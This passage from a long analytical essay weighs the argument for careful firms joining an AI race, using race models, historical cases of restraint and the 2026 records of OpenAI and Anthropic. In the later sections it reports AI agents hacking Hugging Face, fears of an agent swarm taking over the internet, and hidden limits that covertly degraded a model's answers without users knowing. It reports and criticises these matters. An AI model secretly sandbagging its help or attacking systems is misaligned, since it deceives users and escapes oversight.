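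A leader that pauses can also lose its lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. In one equilibrium, the leader holds back until the other firm catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

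The leader will slow down only if it expects the other firm to slow down too. In an example where the rival races whatever happens, a leader that slows down temporarily earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. The difference is small, but it's enough that the leader keeps racing.

What the firms do also depends on how dangerous the race is. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, a rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both racing and restraint are stable, and two evenly matched firms starting at the edge of safety would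 both prefer restraint. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so a prediction of racing can again be self-fulfilling, even among firms that reason perfectly well.

A pause is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. A pause also has to give safety research time to advance. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge stops growing, delay only exposes people to dangerous systems for longer.

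### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that somebody always finishes the race, so it can't provide evidence that the technology is inevitable. The model can show how competitors might behave if the technology is coming, but not whether governments could stop it or whether the technology is possible.

Most of these models also assume that a team's precautions protect only its own AI, but other teams can copy a safety method. Suppose the careful group in the worked example has only a 10% chance of leading, but its methods cut the rivals' risk from 0.22 to 0.18. Total risk falls to 0.163, so joining is worthwhile after all. But if the group could develop equally good methods without joining, cutting the original risk from 0.20 to 0.18, total risk would be slightly lower, at 0.162. The argument for joining then depends on whether safety researchers need to build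 the most advanced systems themselves.

Sharing discoveries can change the race. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish everything they learn about capabilities slow down to the pace of the common rule, because nobody can get ahead. Real laboratories publish late and keep some results private, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published results. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a more limited bargain, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep such a deal even if nobody enforces it.

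Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge or agree to avoid a race to the bottom, but they leave such agreements out of their equations. They also treat enmity as fixed, although they recommend reducing it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a newcomer may start a race among developers who had been hesitating, and a model that assumes everyone is already racing will leave out that harm.

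Finally, each competitor in these models is a single decision-maker whose goals never change. Real companies take on investors and replace their executives, and a company that starts out careful may come to resemble its rivals. In the worked example, joining does harm if the group's own risk rises above 0.19, even when the group is certain to lead.

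## The historical record of technologies pursued, delayed and given up

Race models are based on the assumption that somebody will build the technology. Clune believed this in 2019 because he could hardly think of a powerful technology that people had failed to invent soon after they became able to. He gave no examples. His claim is hard to test because anyone who names a technology that nobody built also has to show that somebody could have built it.

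### Discoveries made more than once

The best evidence on Clune's side is a 1922 list, compiled by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. The technology writer Kevin Kelly's examples in *Progression of the Inevitable* include Neptune, whose existence two scientists independently predicted in 1846, and the steamboat, which has five rival inventors.

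Robert Merton took the idea further in 1961 with the hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). If so, a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, still thought genius mattered, because although others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, it would have taken many people to make them all. On this view, an exceptional AI researcher is replaceable, but only by many people and perhaps not quickly.

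All this supports the weaker form of the inevitability premise, that one group's abstention won't prevent a technology. It gives much less support to the stronger form, that nobody could prevent it even by acting together. Ogburn and Thomas listed only discoveries and inventions that people had made, so their list can't show how many feasible inventions nobody made. The list also shows little about restraint, since it includes discoveries that nobody thought might be dangerous, such as that of Neptune.

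Merton warned that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". One condition is that enough researchers work on the problem. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If funders cut the number of people working on it, he wrote, the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for a time. He was warning governments against cutting duplicate research to save money, but a government could use the same reasoning to slow a technology down. In 2019 very few researchers were working on AI-GAs, and Clune was trying to recruit more.

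The word "soon" in Clune's sentence is harder to defend. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, points out in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time, according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Despite this need, people didn't get round to developing penicillin, though nobody had decided to hold it back.

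### Counting things that don't exist

Maas has collected cases in which people decided whether a technology went ahead. By his count, between 31 and 38 countries at least seriously considered developing nuclear weapons, and most ended up without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

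Maas argues that these examples don't come to mind easily because people remember the weapons that armies built and forget the ones that were cancelled. This is a particular problem for Clune's argument, because "I struggle to think of" examples only describes what Clune can recall, and technologies that nobody built are hard to recall.

People who look for restraint are prone to the opposite bias and may count technologies that were simply bad. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky. Maas blames the decline of early electric cars partly on the more masculine image of petrol cars, but the electric cars also had poor batteries. His longer list has about 160 candidates, but he says many of them need much more analysis, so the list does not establish 160 cases of restraint.

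AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has been stricter. In AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, it separates three cases that it investigated from a longer list of merely plausible ones. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes the three:

- Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, yet climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments.
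- Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran such a trial of a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route.

Korzekwa thinks some of this caution was a mistake. His main doubt about the cases is who would have profited. A cooler planet is worth trillions to everybody, but no company can charge for it. The incentive people resisted may therefore have been much smaller than the total value suggests, whereas AI companies expect to capture much of their products' value.

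Geoengineering also shows how fragile a taboo can be. The taboo against studying it broke in 2006, when the influential climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. That looks a lot like the spiral that Glover thought a prominent person could set off.

None of these technologies has vanished. Delay means people build something later than they could have, regulation means they build it under rules, and abandonment means they don't build it. Abandonment is the clearest counterexample to Clune's claim, but a long delay also contradicts the "soon" in it. For anyone who thinks AI safety research needs more time, a delay could be very valuable.

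### Biologists who stopped

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, was horrified and contacted Berg. Mertz gave the experiment up.

Her restraint didn't stop others from developing the technique. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how John Morrow, another of Berg's students, cloned animal genes in bacteria two years later with the biologists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. The prediction that someone else would do it was right about the general method, but the experiment that had alarmed Pollack remained undone because Morrow and his colleagues didn't use a tumour virus.

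In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking all scientists to suspend the experiments they considered most dangerous with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the experiments under strict rules.

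The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued those rules in July 1976. The rules required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. Researchers doing the most dangerous permitted work needed airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments they also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws but passed none, so the NIH could enforce the rules mainly by withholding money.

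Asilomar was a delay of about seven months, followed by regulation. The organisers never meant to give the technology up. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the early fears were greatly overstated, and the NIH later loosened the rules. Still, competing scientists all stopped at once, without a law or treaty, because respected colleagues asked them to.

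They also stopped just before there was money to be made from the work. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer's work led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone insulin. Yi finds little evidence that regulation controlled these commercial races.

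Governments have been less decisive about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In 2011 researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu more contagious in ferrets (KFF Health News, *federal moratorium lifted on funding to make germs more lethal*). In October 2014 the US government paused funding for this kind of "gain-of-function" work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The government ended it three years later with NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) and introduced a new system for reviewing proposals.

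In July 2026 the government changed course again. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director announced the first explicit federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers only government-funded work, although officials will look into rules for private research too, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

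Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, fears that the policy could be both too loose and too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. So a government can stop a line of research within months if it funds the work, but it is less good at stopping the right projects or sticking to its decision.

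A scientist went ahead with human germline editing despite calls for a ban. Such editing changes the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. *Trust in Science* compares the early debate with Asilomar, since in both, scientists talked informally, published a call for a ban, and then held a larger conference. At an international summit in December 2015, the organisers declared it irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to protect them from HIV.

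The norm failed to stop He Jiankui, but it didn't collapse. Scientists around the world condemned his experiment, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and there was no rush of imitators. AI Impacts points out that countries have mostly left human genetic modification alone without any explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. That restraint may not last. In 2025 a startup called Preventive announced it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

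Human cloning is a clearer counterexample to Clune's claim. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. A defender of Clune could reply that cloning people isn't very useful. That's partly right, but the claim becomes true by definition if "powerful" comes to mean "something that people went on to build".

### Mirror bacteria

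Mirror bacteria are the newest case that bears on the careful-leader argument. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and natural life uses only one of the two. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to eat them. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and they recommended that nobody do it unless compelling new evidence showed it was safe.

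Some of the 38 had been working towards a mirror cell themselves. The biologist Kate Adamala had been trying to make one, and she stopped. Some of the people best placed to make a mirror cell thus publicly explained why they wouldn't. She and the others could have argued instead that a less careful laboratory would eventually make one, so they should do it first and develop the defences.

The US government has since acted on the same concern. Its July 2026 policy also bars federal funding for mirror-life research, Huxiu reports, though no government had outlawed the research by then and scientists disagree about the funding ban.

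The case of mirror bacteria is promising, but it isn't yet a proven case of abandonment. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium today, so nobody has had to resist using a working method. Researchers also lose little by giving it up, because chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules, including possible drugs, without making anything that lives and reproduces. Restraint in open-ended AI would be much easier to argue for if developers could separate the valuable parts from the dangerous parts as clearly as chemists can here.

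### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent for "better us than them", and it began with an attempt at restraint. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd and a few others asked their colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, so that Germany couldn't use them. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compares this with the biologists' moratorium of 1974. The physicists had less success at first because a French group published anyway, and the secrecy took hold only in 1940.

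Fear of a German atomic bomb gave the Allies a good reason to start building their own. German chemists had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest physicists alive, was still working in Germany. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and it handed the research to civilians. Heisenberg and his colleagues never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Allies found out how little progress Germany had made in November 1944, when an intelligence team read German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

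Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. The project continued after Germany surrendered the following May, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, although it had not been racing Japan to build them.

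Nearly all the Manhattan Project physicists stayed after Germany had given up its effort to build a bomb. In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled that the reason his colleagues gave most often was that they wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but were worried about their careers. In July 1945, Szilárd and about seventy others signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but by then the decision wasn't theirs to make.

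I don't think this shows that the original fear was an excuse.

 

In 1942 the Allies couldn't know how weak the German atomic bomb programme was, and underestimating it would have been a worse mistake than overestimating it. But nobody had decided in advance what would justify stopping the Allied programme. By the time the Allies learned how weak the German programme was, their scientists had nearly finished a bomb and had many new reasons to complete it.

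The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, which suggests that somebody would have built one before long even if the United States hadn't. But Soviet scientists copied an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to them from Los Alamos. By building a bomb first, the Americans had shown that it was possible and, unintentionally, how to do it. The episode supports the inevitability premise but undermines the premise that joining the race doesn't worsen it.

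The argument for going first was also stronger in one respect for the physicists than it is for AI developers, because the Allies could keep a bomb in a warehouse until somebody decided to use it. If self-improving AI is dangerous because its builders can't control it, building it before a rival does won't protect them.

### What helped, and how open-ended AI compares

A technology was easier to restrain when few people could build it, when it needed expensive equipment that outsiders could see, when it offered little profit, or when researchers shared a norm against it. The scores for open-ended AI on these conditions are rough judgements.

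| What helped | Where it helped | Score for open-ended AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few capable builders | Mirror bacteria | Medium |
| Costly, visible inputs | Nuclear power | Medium |
| Weak commercial demand | Geoengineering | Low |
| A shared norm | Germline editing | Low |

Small teams can do open-ended research. POET needed only small neural networks, and Recursive launched with a small staff. But most laboratories couldn't afford a computing deal like the one Recursive signed with Amazon. This limit on who can work at the largest scale will weaken as computing gets cheaper and researchers publish their methods.

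Data centres are also expensive and easy to find, but Korzekwa points out that inspectors may struggle to tell one that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. They would soon recognise a nuclear power station under construction. To tell data centres apart, they would need companies to let them see what the computers are doing.

Commercial demand is the biggest difference between open-ended AI and most of the technologies that were successfully restrained. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas observes that governments and companies found it easier to drop projects that promised no profit until they were finished. Open-ended AI can earn money at every stage, since a coding agent that improves itself only a little can already be sold.

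Korzekwa doubts that a taboo can still work in a field where so many people have built their careers. Mirror-life researchers could agree to stop while there were only a few of them. Such an agreement was more realistic for AI-GAs in 2019 than it is now.

Low scores make restraint difficult but not impossible. Several governments limited nuclear power even though it had plenty of customers. Similar success with AI might not be enough, though, because a single powerful system might endanger everyone. The norm against germline editing could survive one breach because He Jiankui's experiment affected only a few children.

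### What governments can do now

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some biological research should not happen "in any circumstance", at home or abroad. Few governments have so bluntly rejected the idea that a line of research is inevitable. The same policy is much less strict about AI. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), officials will form a group to monitor the use of AI in biology but won't cut off its funding. A ban on government funding would have little effect on Recursive, because its money comes from investors.

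A country that limits its own companies will also want some assurance about its rivals. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

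These talks still count slightly against Socher's claim that other countries won't slow down until they are ahead, because two rival governments have said publicly that AI needs limits. But neither has promised to slow anything down, and human control over weapons is a separate issue from whether a company may automate its own research.

Even a treaty may not stop its members from developing a weapon they have promised to give up. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, now has 188 member states but no system for checking that they comply. Imperiale and Casadevall note that there has been no documented biological attack by one state on another since then. Yet the Soviet Union, which had joined, secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. An unverified treaty may help a good deal when the danger lies in using a technology, but less when it lies in developing it, as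 it may with self-improving AI, because a secret programme could be enough to cause the disaster.

The draft SAFE AI Act, circulating in the US Congress in December 2026, addresses some of these problems. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see what the data centres are doing, and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, the power that matters most for recursive self-improvement. If Congress passed it, American companies could no longer argue that their domestic rivals would carry on regardless.

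That proposal is serious, but it isn't yet evidence that the government can carry it out. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The whole race lasts 18 months or less in the scenario behind Gan's model.

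## What happened when AI companies were founded to be the careful ones

OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, both acted on the careful-leader argument. Each hoped to be a safer developer at the front of the field, and both reached the front. Their records are messy evidence on three of the premises: that careful leaders improve the outcome, that joining gives careful people a real chance to lead or influence others, and that joining doesn't speed up the race too much.

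### Someone other than Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In it, Altman drew a "better us than others" conclusion from the inevitability premise, four years before Clune's paper on AI-GAs.

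Google bought DeepMind, then the most ambitious AI laboratory, in 2014. OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders put the argument more gently in public, saying that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They also hoped to work without needing to make money, but in 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm to pay for computing, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

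Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020, and they founded Anthropic the next year. In a 2023 essay on its safety views, the company argued that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need to work on such models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues more broadly that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" was to prove that a careful company could also succeed commercially, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

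Amodei's version of the argument improves on Altman's because it includes a mechanism by which a careful company could influence its rivals. We would expect rivals to copy Anthropic's precautions if the mechanism works, and mainly to copy its products or hurry to beat them if it fails.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude, its AI model, by the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research and didn't release it, partly because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but let few outsiders try it.

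OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Managers at Google declared a "code red", and within ten weeks the company had announced its own chatbot. Microsoft was by then adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

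Anthropic held back, and within months OpenAI gave the public a chatbot anyway. A believer in inevitability can cite this, but OpenAI had itself started out as the careful alternative, and several of Anthropic's founders had helped build earlier models in the series behind its chatbot. The episode is the best evidence against the premise that careful entrants don't speed things up, because Google, the company Altman had wanted to beat, had been holding back and changed its behaviour suddenly after OpenAI's release.

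It is better evidence about products than about research. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind all these chatbots, in 2017, and would presumably have kept building larger ones without encouragement from OpenAI.

People who had helped to found or run OpenAI also went on to lead three rival developers. One was Anthropic. Musk, a founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, another founder and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The careful-leader argument seems to lead to new companies in this way, because anyone who loses faith in a careful company has much the same reason to start another as its founders had. The race models don't include this effect, because the number of teams is one of their assumptions.

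AI companies founded to be careful attracted investment. The Future of Life Institute cites an investor presentation, leaked in 2023, in which Anthropic proposed a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". According to TechCrunch, which obtained the presentation, Anthropic also told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That prediction would give investors who believed it a reason to fund faster development.

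OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026. Todd notes that more revenue means more money for computing. Combined revenue would not have grown this fast if Anthropic had only taken customers from OpenAI. But it might have grown nearly as fast without Anthropic, because the models became much more useful over the same years.

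### Precautions that spread

The race to the top has had some success too. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI at the time, so a company evidently doesn't need to lead to influence the leaders. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because outside researchers had helped develop the idea and governments were pressing every large developer for promises.

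California later made part of this practice compulsory with SB 53, which requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. 404 Media reports that Anthropic supported the law and opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using Democratic states to bring in "Woke AI" and other AI regulations. Support for regulation is more convincing when a company loses political goodwill by giving it. But the pressure had an effect. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, stressed how much he agreed with the vice president, and the title presents the company as a contestant in a national race.

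The motives behind Anthropic's other positions are less clear. When it explained a donation to the campaign group Public First Action, Anthropic called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Both measures might keep AI away from authoritarian governments, but they would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. The Future of Life Institute complains that Anthropic wouldn't back an earlier California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and that experts have criticised a federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 as too weak. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is better evidence of public spirit because the law binds Anthropic itself.

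Safety research has mixed effects as well. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed that people could train an AI by repeatedly choosing which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. The technique made models more polite and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but it also made them a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted. Someone who joins the race to do safety research can't assume that their work will only make AI safer.

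### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic has also disclosed more about its research than a company normally would. In 2026 it invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to measure whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

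The main measurement uses an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic maintains. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| What METR compared | New rate as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
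| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are. Either could explain the third row even if Anthropic has not accelerated more than its rivals.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in computing doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. METR guessed, with much less confidence, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If that guess is right and the pace has doubled, then on a simple reading Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance.

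The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can mark. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that developers now train their models on such tasks, so better scores don't necessarily mean better research. He cites an experiment in which AI agents handled the engineering on unpublished research questions but couldn't tell when an approach had failed and they should start again. METR partly agrees. It reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

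Readers can't check the rest of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the analysis behind that finding is missing too, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

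Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a good one for a company that worries about races. But the public would need the redacted evidence to judge how dangerous Anthropic's progress is, and that same evidence might help others match it.

METR did show that outside scrutiny can correct a company. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a doubling plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the figures there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had judged in May that Anthropic's February risk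 report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still invited it back.

The acceleration is weaker evidence against the careful-leader argument than it looks, because METR measured how fast Anthropic is improving its models, not how much Anthropic's existence has sped up everyone else. The finding supports the premise that a careful newcomer can get to the front, but it also suggests that such a company doesn't slow down by itself once it gets there.

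### Warnings and sales pitches

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows how a company can believe that a technology is dangerous and still find reasons to speed towards it.

In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how much of its research it was handing over to AI. The company wrote that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. Its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree.

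A company that calls a technology avoidable can't defend building it by saying that nobody could prevent it. Anthropic relies on the weaker claim that stopping alone would achieve little. In a remark quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), the company said that a pause by one laboratory would "change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. The company is probably right about who would lead, but a pause could still slow the race. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint slows the others. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the company was calling for an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares.

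Within days Anthropic took the more unusual step of putting hidden limits on how well its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, could help people develop frontier language models. Willison (2026) reports that an article by Jonathon Ready drew attention to the details, which were in the 319-page document that accompanied the release. When someone asked for help with, say, designing AI chips, the software could alter the request or the model's internal workings to make the answer less useful, without the user knowing. Anthropic said it did this because the models were increasingly able to accelerate their own development, and it expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

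Researchers were furious, and Anthropic withdrew the policy. Secrecy was one problem, because a user who gets a bad answer from a model with hidden limits can't tell whether the model is wrong or was deliberately made unhelpful. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard also objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the policy would slow everyone except the leader. He proposed instead that whichever company has the top model should bar itself from using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it.

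Howard claimed that under his rule the frontier would not advance, by definition. That's too strong, because a second company could use the leader's model to overtake it, and the leader could go on working without the model. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement down anyway. His criticism of Anthropic is still good. If a company says that AI is improving itself too fast and then restrains only its competitors, its caution is hard to distinguish from ambition.

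On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, writing that over the previous few months he had become convinced that AI companies must pace their progress so that safety work can keep up. He had been alarmed when OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet. This was a significant change to the middle way. For five years Anthropic had tried to make developers compete on safety, and its chief executive now thought this wasn't enough.

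The following week, the company disclosed that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, according to *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (Associated Press, 2026). "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

By November, Anthropic was describing self-improvement to investors as a strength. In a video for them, co-founder Tom Brown said the company keeps finding "compute multipliers", techniques for training an equally capable model with less computing. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 chips can do the work of 100. Brown said these discoveries build on one another, give Anthropic an advantage that is hard to copy, and could come even faster as the company approaches recursive self-improvement.

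Anthropic warned investors in its share filing that errors in one model could pass into the next, and that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards (quoted in Carpenter (2026), *Anthropic's IPO statement*). It also wrote that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that it already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

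Anthropic, which started with $124 million in 2021, raised about $81 billion in its first sale of shares, the most any company has raised in one, according to the Associated Press. The shares began trading on 19 November. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, argues that shareholders will now push Anthropic to put revenue first. The company has a trust that is supposed to protect its mission, but one former employee doubted that the trust has "any meaningful power".

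### The MisAnthropic Statement

The day before trading began, about ninety prominent people accused Anthropic of racing. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety organised their declaration, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, publicised it, and the institute's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed it.

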